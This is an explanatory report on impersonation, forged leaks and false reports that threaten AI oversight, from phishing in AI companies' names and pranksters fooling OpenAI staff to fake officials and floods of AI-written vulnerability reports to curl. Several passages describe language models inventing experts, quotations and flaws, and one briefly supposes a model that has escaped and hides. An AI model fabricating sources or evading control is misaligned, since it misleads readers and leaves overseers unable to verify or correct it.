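- Over three days in April, emails from "Anthropic Teams" reached people at more than 2,000 organisations. They claimed that the recipient had broken the rules for using Claude and had to appeal. The last page was offline when Microsoft investigated, but Microsoft thinks it imitated a Microsoft sign-in, in order to take over the recipient's account.
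- Within hours of the Chinese company DeepSeek previewing its V4 model, someone published a fake installer containing software that steals information. For one search on Bing, the fake ranked above DeepSeek's official page.
- In May, emails in ChatGPT's name asked for credit card details. On one day the campaign sent as many as 100,000.

These campaigns mostly targeted ordinary customers and businesses, but a stolen work account can hold other people's secrets as well as its owner's. A newsroom or outside evaluator that uses Claude would have reason to open a message about losing access to it, and a thief who then got into the account might find a whistleblower's emails without looking for them.

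### The unsigned letter of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned five days later. Around the time of his return, a letter supposedly from former employees appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. It accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation". Elon Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, posted a link to it and wrote that the concerns seemed worth investigating. Gizmodo reprinted the letter.

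The letter was unsigned, so readers couldn't tell whether its writers had ever worked at OpenAI. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* noted that the letter gave few specifics and reported, citing unnamed sources, that the board had never received it. The letter could still be genuine, since former employees who distrusted the board, or who wanted to reach the public first, might have posted it without sending it to the board.

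The writers may have had good reason to hide their names, but they left out details that a reporter could have checked without knowing who they were. Musk then posted a link to the letter, which brought it a large audience. A reader who trusted him might have taken the link as a sign that the letter was genuine, though his comment only called for an investigation.

### Experts who don't exist

False insiders may appear even when nobody is plotting to deceive. In 2026 a site called News-USA Today, unconnected to the newspaper USA Today, quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, within two months. EFF had never heard of any of them, and it got no answer when it tried to reach the site's listed contacts. The site then published an article quoting EFF's executive director, "Jared Cohen", who was also invented. The site's operators may have ignored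 EFF's messages or never read them.

EFF doesn't claim to know whether AI wrote the articles, but it observes that media companies use AI because it costs less than paying journalists. Language models are known for making up plausible names and quotations. If one wrote these articles, it may have invented the experts because news articles usually quote some, without anyone intending to harm EFF.

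A site like this could just as easily invent a safety researcher at an AI company and have them call a model safe or dangerous. EFF noticed because it knows its own staff. An AI company would notice too, but readers might not believe a company that denied employing someone who had just criticised it.

None of these incidents involved a forged leak about the dangers of an AI system or an invented employee warning of them. The 2023 letter comes closest, but it was mostly about the conduct of two executives, and the people who wrote it may have been who they claimed to be.

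### How newsrooms check an insider

Many newsrooms follow a two-source rule, which requires a second source before publication. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Holding the Line* that such checks are getting harder. Forgers can now fabricate the websites, documents and phone voices that reporters used to check claims against. To confirm one fact, reporters must therefore first confirm the facts it rests on, which takes time and specialist staff that mostly only the largest newsrooms have.

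Detection software can help a reporter expose a careless forger, but it can't prove that an honest whistleblower's evidence is genuine. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support, which spread in July 2026. Detection tools eventually identified it as fake because it carried an AI watermark. A few days later McConnell's office released a real photograph, and none of the tools could prove that it was genuine.

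Reporters therefore still have to question the source and investigate the story, and many of their checks put a genuine source at risk.

The hoaxer complained to Newton that other news organisations wanted too much personal information. This was a clever excuse, because real sources have the same worry. Once a reporter knows a source's name, anyone who gets into the reporter's email or phone may learn it too. The hoaxer wrote "Bye" when Newton asked for a name, but a frightened engineer might have done the same. A source's refusal to give a name is a good reason not to publish yet, but it is much weaker evidence that the source is fake.

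Reporters can check a leaked document against court filings, patents or earlier leaks from the same company. This adds no risk for the source if the reporter finds those other documents independently. Handing over the leaked document itself is riskier, because the company may keep records of who opened it. The source could retype the important passages instead, but then the reporter has only the source's word that the original exists. Showing the document to an outside expert, as Newton did, adds another person who might talk. In a field as small as AI safety, that person may also recognise who wrote it.

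A reporter can test a stranger with questions that only an insider could answer, but only if the reporter already knows the answers or can get them from someone else. Suppose the reporter thinks the stranger is as likely to be real as fake, and asks three unrelated questions. A real employee gets each right 95% of the time, and an impostor 20%. If the stranger gets all three right, the odds that they are real are (0.95/0.20)³, or about 107 to 1. If a language model supplied with everything public about the company lets an impostor get each one right 60% of the time, the odds fall to about 4 to 1.

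The reporter can ask harder questions, but answering them shrinks the source's *anonymity set*, the group of people who could be the sender. At a company with 4,000 employees, perhaps 3,000 know the name of the internal chat system, 300 know the codename of an unreleased model, and 12 attended the meeting where a manager postponed a safety test. Hardly any impostor could describe that meeting, but a source who does so has only 11 colleagues to hide among if the answer gets out. Answers to easier questions can also narrow the set when combined. If 300 people know the codename and 300 work in the London office, and the two facts are unrelated, only about 22 people fit both.

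Newton asked the hoaxer for a colleague who could act as a second source, and the hoaxer had none to offer. A real whistleblower might not have one either, since naming a colleague means telling them about the leak or exposing them without their consent. As Douceur's result suggests, a colleague whom the source introduces also proves little. A reporter does better to find a second source through their own contacts, without mentioning the first source. Even then, the second source may tell their manager that a reporter is asking questions.

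Asking the company can settle a question quickly, as it did with the badge, but it also warns the company that someone may be leaking. "Do your engineers' badges carry the Uber Eats logo?" reveals very little, but if a reporter quotes a document's title, the company learns which file to look into, and perhaps whom to suspect. Reporters can leave such questions until the other checks are done, so that they don't prompt a search for a source whose story they will never use.

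Some checks require almost nothing from the source. Campbell needed only to know how priority delivery works, and Alecci asked for the documents by another route. Starting with these checks spares an honest source some of the riskier ones. This matters most for people with far more to lose than to gain, because even a small risk of exposure can keep them from talking. A cryptographic proof of employment might let them avoid showing a badge, but a reporter would still have to find out whether their story was true.

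## What happens when someone poses as a regulator, an official or an auditor?

In November 2026, The Intercept revealed that three senior OpenAI employees had spent 17 minutes on a video call discussing military AI with someone they believed was Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. They were really talking to Vovan and Lexus, two Russian comedians who have prank-called famous people since 2011. Biddle (2026) notes in *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* that the pair's pranks have often suited Russian foreign policy, and that they deny working with the Russian government.

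The three employees had plenty of experience with governments. Sasha Baker, who runs national security policy at OpenAI, and Caroline Zier, who leads its strategic initiatives, both held senior posts at the US Department of Defense. Ben Crampton, who handles European national security, worked in the European Union and the United Nations.

The comedians asked about selling Ukraine AI for offensive military use. Crampton answered that OpenAI wanted "as deep a relationship as we possibly can" with Ukraine, but might not get there straight away. *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes Crampton as saying that many of OpenAI's leaders wouldn't want its technology used in offensive operations, and that "our task is to explain" that the line between offence and defence can be "quite conditional". The employees also referred to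 talks with the US Department of Defense about supplying Ukraine with AI tools.

Crampton then told the callers that OpenAI had a contact in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, mainly through a colleague in Washington who used to work with the ministry's Delta team. That description probably fits only one person, even without a name. An employee who described a whistleblower this way to someone posing as a regulator could expose the whistleblower just as easily.

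Vovan says the meeting was simple to arrange. By his account, the pair contacted a senior Ukrainian official working in San Francisco, who offered to set it up. Vovan deceives people professionally, so his account may be unreliable. If it's true, a genuine official introduced the pair to OpenAI's staff, presumably after being fooled too. Neither Biddle nor Wilkins reports that the pair used AI to change a face or a voice, and they were fooling politicians long before voice clones became convincing.

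OpenAI said it had started investigating the call's authenticity weeks before the article appeared and, after working with the authorities, had concluded that it was a prank. It also said it had acted to prevent similar situations, but did not explain how. The comedians published the recording because they wanted publicity, whereas a spy would have kept it secret and asked for another meeting.

Companies and research groups can't protect themselves from fake officials just by ignoring messages. An engineer can usually ignore a reporter's message without losing anything, but a company that ignores a real regulator may break the law, and a research group that ignores a congressional committee may lose its chance to influence a bill. People who deal with officials also often hear first from an assistant or a go-between, so an unfamiliar name on the first email doesn't seem odd.

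### Senior American officials on Signal

The FBI warned in May 2025 that people posing as senior US officials were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages, many of them to current or former officials and their contacts. The impostors tried to build rapport and then get into the recipient's personal accounts, for instance by sending a link that supposedly led to another messaging app. An official's account holds contact details for other officials, so each account they got into would make the next approach easier.

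In that May warning, the FBI dated the campaign to April 2025. Seven months later, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced such messages back to at least 2023. The impostors posed as White House officials, Cabinet members, members of Congress and senior state officials. They usually opened with a subject the target knew well and asked almost at once to move to an encrypted app such as Signal. Some then raised the prospect of a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. Others asked for a copy of a passport, a money transfer, or a code that would let the impostor's device copy the target's contact list.

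Some of the requests the FBI describes would be hard to recognise as attacks. Impostors asked targets about trade and security negotiations, and asked to be introduced to people the targets knew. Neither request involves a link, a file or a payment, so security software has nothing to block. An evaluator who has just tested a new model might well expect a question about it from the White House. The comedians say they reached OpenAI through an introduction.

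The FBI did not say in either warning how many people the impostors approached or deceived. It advised anyone who receives such a message to find the official's number independently and call it.

In mid-June 2025, someone posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened a Signal account with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov", according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. Signal users can choose any display name, so the official-looking address was not evidence that the account was Rubio's. The impostor used AI to imitate him, contacted at least five people (three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress) and left voicemails for at least two of them.

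Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, quotes a US official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", but the department still warned all its embassies and consulates. According to the cable, the department faced no direct cyber threat, but anything it had shared with a target could leak if the impostor got into the target's accounts. A regulator that shares a confidential incident report with another agency runs the same risk, because an impostor can get the report by deceiving either of them.

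An earlier impostor had posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and texts to elected officials and business executives. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts in Wiles's personal phone. Some recipients heard a voice like hers, which AI may have generated. The calls didn't come from Wiles's number, but recipients had reason to think the caller knew her, because the caller knew how to reach them. A list of the people who would take a public figure's call is much harder to get than recordings of that person's voice, which are easy to find online. An evaluator's or safety researcher's contact list may be worth more to an impostor than anything a cloned voice could get from one person on it.

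### A draft bill that contained spyware

In the summer of 2025, several US trade groups, law firms and government agencies received an email in the name of John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The sender asked for feedback on proposed sanctions against China and told recipients that their "insights are essential", according to SecurityWeek. The attached file, which looked like a draft of the legislation, contained spyware.

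The email came from a non-government address shortly before US and Chinese officials held talks in Sweden. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reports that analysts traced the spyware to a hacking group tied to China's Ministry of State Security, and that the FBI and the Capitol Police were investigating. Moolenaar told the Michigan radio station WCMU (2025) that the hackers had also targeted think tanks and at least one foreign government.

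The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence the day after the story broke. His letter (Krishnamoorthi, 2025) cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that the spyware would have given the hackers deep access to the network of any recipient who opened the draft. He also asked whether such impersonation had led to a successful break-in at any US organisation, so apparently even a leader of the committee didn't know.

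The lure was well chosen because congressional committees do ask outsiders to comment on drafts. After METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI incidents in September 2026, an email from the subcommittee's staff with a draft bill attached would have seemed normal. Few organisations would want to offend a committee by refusing to open its draft.

Krishnamoorthi also worried that people would doubt the committee's genuine emails. If experts don't answer those emails promptly, the committee will write worse laws. The hackers could do this damage even if no recipient opened the file.

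Investigators are targets too. According to Moolenaar, hackers emailed four of the committee's staff in January 2025, while the staff were working on a confidential investigation into ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned crane maker. The hackers tried to get them to open files and links that would have given the hackers access to their systems. An office that investigates AI companies would also hold confidential material, including whatever whistleblowers had told it.

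### Fake complaint centres and fake immigration officers

Impostors can pose as the office where people report wrongdoing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes fraudsters, very likely in Cambodia, who targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. They invented at least six law firms and posed as real lawyers, offering to recover the money. They also imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Clicking "file a complaint" on a fake version of its website led to a Telegram account the fraudsters controlled.

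The fraudsters used ChatGPT mostly to translate their messages, but also to make props such as a New York bar association membership card. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered the money, then demanded a 15% "service fee" before they would hand it over. Their messages suggest that they took thousands of dollars from individual victims, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI banned the accounts. In July 2026 the FBI was still warning about people who posed as IC3 staff, using AI-generated videos and fake websites that collected visitors' personal details.

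IC3 is also where the FBI tells people to report impostors who pose as senior officials. Someone who realised that a message from a Cabinet member was fake might therefore search for IC3 and find someone posing as it.

An imitation of the AI Office's whistleblower tool could do much more harm than a fake IC3. It would collect the names and evidence of people who fear losing their jobs, and the real office wouldn't know that they had tried to contact it. The fraudsters gave victims false confidentiality agreements to discourage them from seeking help elsewhere. This tactic would work even better on whistleblowers, because they would probably expect such an agreement and find it reassuring, while a fraud victim might find it strange.

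OpenAI also banned an account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. According to one of these reports, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. The user also quoted a security official as saying that operators had forged US county court documents in the hope of getting a social media platform to take something down. The official admitted that they hadn't followed through on the attempt, but thought it showed potential.

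OpenAI couldn't confirm either story, and officials who write progress reports have a reason to exaggerate. But OpenAI found online activity that matched other claims by the same user. For example, the user described spreading a false obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023. The reports are probably not entirely invented, but outsiders can't tell whether the immigration visit, call or letter took place, or whether the dissident stopped speaking.

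Unlike the impersonators in the Rubio and Moolenaar cases, the supposed immigration officials wanted their targets to keep quiet. Someone could use the same method on a safety researcher with a work visa by posing as a federal agent and warning that talking to a reporter would break the law. The researcher might discover within a day that the agent was fake, but only by telling someone, perhaps the employer's lawyers, why an agent might have called.

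In another operation, probably run from China, users of ChatGPT drafted emails from "Nimbus Hub Consulting", a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The emails offered US state officials and policy analysts well-paid advisory work and were meant to move them quickly to a video call. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the users had sent the emails and found no evidence that anyone replied. But one user asked how to install software that swaps faces during live video, and wanted simple instructions because the group were novices. This suggests that they had thought about how to appear on camera, and many careful people would ask for a video call as proof of identity.

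### Could someone pose as an AI evaluator?

None of these impostors posed as METR or as a government body that tests AI, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Someone who tried to fool a company's management this way would probably fail, because the company has a signed agreement with its evaluator and could check with its usual contact there.

An engineer lower in the company would be easier to deceive. Suppose someone claiming to work for METR writes with a question about a transcript from a failed test. The engineer knows that METR is investigating the test but probably doesn't know exactly what the company has agreed to share. A question about secret material wouldn't seem suspicious, since asking about it is part of an evaluator's job. If the message also mentions a colleague who really does work with METR, the engineer may see no reason to check.

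Impostors could deceive the evaluator too. METR's October review of Anthropic relied on the company's internal version of a risk report. Someone posing as an Anthropic employee could send METR a forged "missing appendix", which might waste METR's time or, if METR believed it, distort its conclusions. METR could ask Anthropic whether the appendix was real, but if a genuine employee had sent it without permission, asking would expose them.

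The rules for these contacts are already in dispute, as OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni showed in October 2026. Nobody has suggested that an impostor was involved. When the dismissals became public, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company later called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

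The three researchers gave a different account in a letter and in separate posts. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

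*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Wang she had accessed an executive's email. Wang said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished doing so. All three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

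OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations, and it didn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. It hasn't published the details, perhaps with good reason, since they may be confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell which side is right, and OpenAI's other employees can't learn from the public statements what they may safely tell an evaluator. If the person whose job was to talk to METR could lose that job over how he did it, or could sincerely believe that he had, colleagues without that role have even less idea what they may say.

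This uncertainty could help an impostor. Some employees will stop answering evaluators, so an impostor will get nothing from them. Others may still want to help but move the conversation to a private phone or personal account, where the company's security team can't see it and there are none of the usual signs of a genuine contact, such as a known email address or a shared workspace. An employee who does this is also unlikely to ask the company whether the evaluator is real.

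Even a small risk of being dismissed for talking to a genuine evaluator could stop a researcher from answering. In the simple model given earlier, a researcher with 20 times as much to lose as to gain would answer if 3% of approaches were fake. If talking to a genuine evaluator also carried a 2% chance of the same loss, the researcher would answer only if the contact was more than about 97.1% likely to be real. With 3% of approaches fake, that likelihood is 97%, so the researcher would keep quiet.

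The three researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Narrowing access and routing every exchange through one official contact would make impersonation harder, but METR would then get only what the company chose to share.

### Warnings between governments

Governments can face the same difficulty when one needs to warn another about an AI system. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching announcements from both governments. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

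Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted the United States and China to be able to alert each other quickly if one of their own models was involved in a serious incident. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also have to settle how an official in Beijing who answers a call will know that it comes from Washington.

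A 2008 case unrelated to AI shows the danger of impersonating an official. On 28 November, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from someone claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. The caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against the attackers. Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert, and its military watched anxiously for an Indian attack for the next 24 hours, Reuters reported. Both countries had nuclear weapons. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story, wrote that some world leaders thought an accidental war very likely.

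Mukherjee had made no such call. In his *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), published by the Indian embassy in Washington, he said that India learned of the call from "friends from third countries" and that he had last spoken to Zardari in May. Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, was one of those who asked about it, and rang him during the night for an explanation, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. The Hindu adds that India's foreign ministry may have unintentionally caused some of the confusion.

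Pakistan's government didn't accept that its checks had failed. Its information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted that officials had verified and cross-checked the call under an established procedure (Dawn, 2008). She also said it came from a verified number at India's foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* later identified the caller as Omar Saeed, a militant in prison, using a mobile phone with a British SIM card. Both accounts of the number could be true, because callers can falsify the number the recipient sees, in which case officials verified the number and wrongly took that as proof of who was calling.

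According to Dawn, Saeed tried three governments that night. Saeed called Mukherjee's office first, claiming to be Zardari. Indian officials began checking, and after a while the operator said the minister would get in touch soon. American security checks also stopped Saeed from reaching Rice. Only Pakistan put the call through to its leader. So two of the three governments had procedures that stopped a determined caller during a crisis, without technology that would be hard to obtain today.

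The US–China channel may well reduce the danger once somebody is running it, because an impostor would find it much harder to use a dedicated line between two known offices than to call a president's switchboard. But the channel can only authenticate the office that sends a warning. If someone posing as an engineer at an American company convinced US officials that a model had escaped, those officials could send China a genuine alert about an incident that never happened. Verifying the alert would then mean checking the engineer, whom Chinese officials have no means of questioning.

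A false alarm about AI might also last longer than the one in 2008. Pakistan's military could watch for Indian aircraft and see that none came. But neither the American nor the Chinese government can look inside the other's data centres to check whether a model is still there, and a model that has escaped and is hiding could look much like one that never left.

### What the law forbids

The federal statute that Krishnamoorthi quotes makes it a crime to pretend to be an officer or employee of the United States and either act as one or use the pretence to demand or obtain money, a document or anything else of value. Courts can impose a fine and up to three years in prison.

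The statute covers only impersonation of federal officials. It wouldn't apply to the comedians, who claimed to work for Ukraine, or to someone posing as an officer of California's Office of Emergency Services or the European AI Office, though other laws might. It also wouldn't apply to an impostor who claimed to work for METR, a private nonprofit.

The Federal Trade Commission's rule on impersonation, which took effect in April 2024, fills part of this gap. It bans people from falsely posing as a government body or a business, nonprofits included, and lets the Commission go to court for refunds and civil penalties. But the rule is about commerce, and its main purpose is to stop people from cheating consumers. Someone who sold fake safety certificates in METR's name would be a more obvious target than someone who used the name only to get an engineer talking. The 2024 rule also doesn't cover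 posing as a private individual, such as a named researcher who doesn't claim to speak for an organisation.

The authorities have to find an impostor before they can enforce any law against them. In 2024 the US telecommunications regulator fined Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, $6 million over AI-generated calls that imitated President Joe Biden and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in a primary (CyberScoop, *FBI warns of fake texts, deepfake calls impersonating senior U.S. officials*). Kramer lived in the United States and investigators knew his name, but the State Department could describe the person who imitated Rubio only as an "unknown actor".

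Identifying an impersonator isn't always enough to prosecute them. News reports named APT41 as the hacking group behind the Moolenaar emails, and Krishnamoorthi notes that the US government had repeatedly sanctioned affiliates of groups like it. Vovan and Lexus posted their recording online under their stage names, and their real names are public. But the United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia. Prosecutors have better prospects elsewhere. For example, three people were arrested in Europe over the alleged $129 million fraud against American companies.

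AI companies don't need an extradition treaty to ban accounts or build models that refuse to help. OpenAI did both in the case of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports by the same user described teams that ran Chinese AI models on their own computers, where OpenAI had no account to ban.

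## Can false reports crowd out or discredit real warnings?

In 2025, fewer than one in twenty of the security reports sent to curl described a real vulnerability. curl is a free program that moves data between computers. Its founder, Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that there are perhaps thirty billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. A security team of seven reads the reports. The case is from outside AI oversight, and few of the senders were impostors, but it is the best record of what AI-written reports do to a small office because Stenberg has published figures at almost every stage.

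### How curl stopped paying for reports

From April 2019, curl paid people who found vulnerabilities. The scheme worked well for years, leading to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Then curl began receiving what Stenberg calls "AI slop", meaning long, confident descriptions of flaws that a language model had made up. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 about 20% of reports were obvious slop, and many of the others were no better.

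Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, so it took 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Only one report in twenty was genuine, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability. Some members had only three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg first tried several simpler defences. According to LWN, a news site about free software, a form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee, but thought it would be a burden to run and would keep out some people with genuine findings.

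On 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports and moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for such schemes, to the code-sharing site GitHub. A few weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". The move to GitHub might have caused some of the drop. GitHub turned out to be a poor place to handle confidential reports, and curl returned to HackerOne in March without the rewards.

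The reports then returned in greater numbers than ever, but most of them were now good.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% or more |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half | Below 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | No figure |
| Late October 2026 | About ten a day for several days | No figure |

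Better AI models are a likelier explanation for the improved quality of reports than the end of the rewards. In *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirm the same turn towards more and better reports, and not all of those projects had dropped a reward in January. The rewards probably did attract some of the slop, although comparable projects that paid them, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no similar rise in 2025.

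Accurate reports were harder for the curl team to handle than false ones, which it could at least throw away. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, explains that the team can't ignore a real flaw just because AI found it, and that every one of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI. On 26 October, curl began asking people to post minor vulnerabilities in public, where more volunteers could help, and kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. Ten days later Anthropic, whose scanning service curl had signed up for, sent an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, thinks other people would have found many of these flaws anyway.

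An office that receives warnings about AI can't check them the way curl checks vulnerability reports. A good vulnerability report now comes with a small program that triggers the flaw, and curl's team can run it. Nobody at California's Office of Emergency Services can rerun a test that went wrong inside a private company. Better models will make invented accounts of such a test more convincing, and the office will have no equivalent program to expose them. It can therefore take only some comfort from the spring of 2026, when false reports to curl almost vanished without anyone having to identify the senders. The office also couldn't copy curl's latest remedy, because posting a whistleblower's report in public would show the company what had leaked.

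### Comments under other people's names

Regulators received worse floods of false submissions than curl did, even before language models could write convincing letters. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all content equally. In 2021 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

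About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal that a broadband industry group had paid for. A 19-year-old in California sent another 7.7 million defending the rule, and investigators never traced the source of 1.6 million more on that side, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. The two sides had nearly equal numbers of fake comments, but together these buried the roughly four million comments that investigators didn't count as fake.

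The industry campaign used real people's names and details without their consent. Its contractors were supposed to recruit supporters through adverts that offered rewards such as discounted children's films. Instead they copied names they already held, and one used details stolen in a data breach. One comment was filed in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, who had died seven years earlier (Law&Crime). The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents a comment. Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in total. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud.

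The organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he already favoured. Fake comments can therefore be useful without changing an official's mind, because they can make a decision appear to have public support. Anyone who objects then has to argue that the support is false, and James's office took about four years to establish that.

A more recent case involves AI, but the evidence of forgery is weaker. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality regulator voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Government Technology reports that public records and the regulator's staff confirm the comments came through CiviClick, and that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken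 credit for the campaign.

It is much less clear whether the named senders had agreed. The regulator's staff contacted about 175 of them. Five replied, and three of the five said they hadn't sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. With so few replies, the true share of named senders who hadn't sent one could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the five were typical. They may not have been, because someone who discovers a forged letter in their name has more reason to write back. The regulator didn't definitively conclude that AI had written the comments. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, CleanTechnica (2026) reported.

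Nobody can tell whether the comments decided the vote, though it would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides. Canary Media quotes the regulator's spokesperson as calling the number of comments unusually high. The same tactic could work on AI rules. New York's new AI office will have the power to write such rules, and a company or campaign group could send it thousands of letters in the names of people who have never heard of the proposal.

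The number of comments matters less in deciding whether an incident happened. An official who gets 500 letters about an escaped model should ask what the writers saw. Most will have seen nothing, but the official still has to find the one who did see something.

### Are whistleblower offices receiving AI-written tips?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has one of the largest whistleblower programmes. People whose tips lead to big penalties can collect between 10% and 30% of the money. In 2024, Schneier and Sanders predicted in *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* that AI could multiply the number of tips exponentially. The SEC's figures don't support that prediction so far, though they do show a flood of another kind.

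| Fiscal year | All tips | From two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| 2024 | about 25,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the law firm Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, and those for 2025 from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In 2024, two people sent more tips than everyone else combined. Carlton Fields doubts that the tips were very useful. The SEC doesn't explain how the pair produced so many, or mention AI in the report.

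The two senders who submitted 12,000 tips are a nuisance, but the SEC evidently knows which tips are theirs and can deal with them together. It couldn't do that if each tip came under a different name. Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third in 2025. AI may have contributed to that rise, but so may many other factors.

Companies' internal hotlines show a smaller rise. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record and nearly 5% above the previous record. The share of reports that investigators could substantiate fell slightly. NAVEX attributes the volume to healthier reporting cultures, an explanation that reflects well on the companies that buy its hotline software.

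AI's effect is clearest in complaints offices. Ireland's data protection regulator reported a surge in complaints as people used AI to write them, and asked the public to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). In Britain, TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes public bodies struggling with "AI clog". *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collects 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions, and distinguishes a rise in the number of requests from a rise in the complexity of each one. Limiting the number of requests per person won't help much with a single forty-page complaint.

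Most of these complainants are presumably real people with real grievances, and some couldn't have written a complaint without help. An office that treats AI-written text as a sign of fraud would turn them away.

No AI incident channel appears to have reported a flood of false reports. This is only weakly reassuring, because the channels are new and California's office won't publish its first summary until 2027. The earlier screening calculation, in which four in five reports that reach investigators are fake, therefore describes a risk rather than an observed rate.

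### Xi Jinping signs a letter

Public warnings face a different danger. Nobody needs to bury them if a few false details make them look foolish.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone could add a name through a web form. Within a day or so, the list included the names of Xi Jinping, China's president, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said on Twitter that he hadn't signed the letter and disagreed with its premise.

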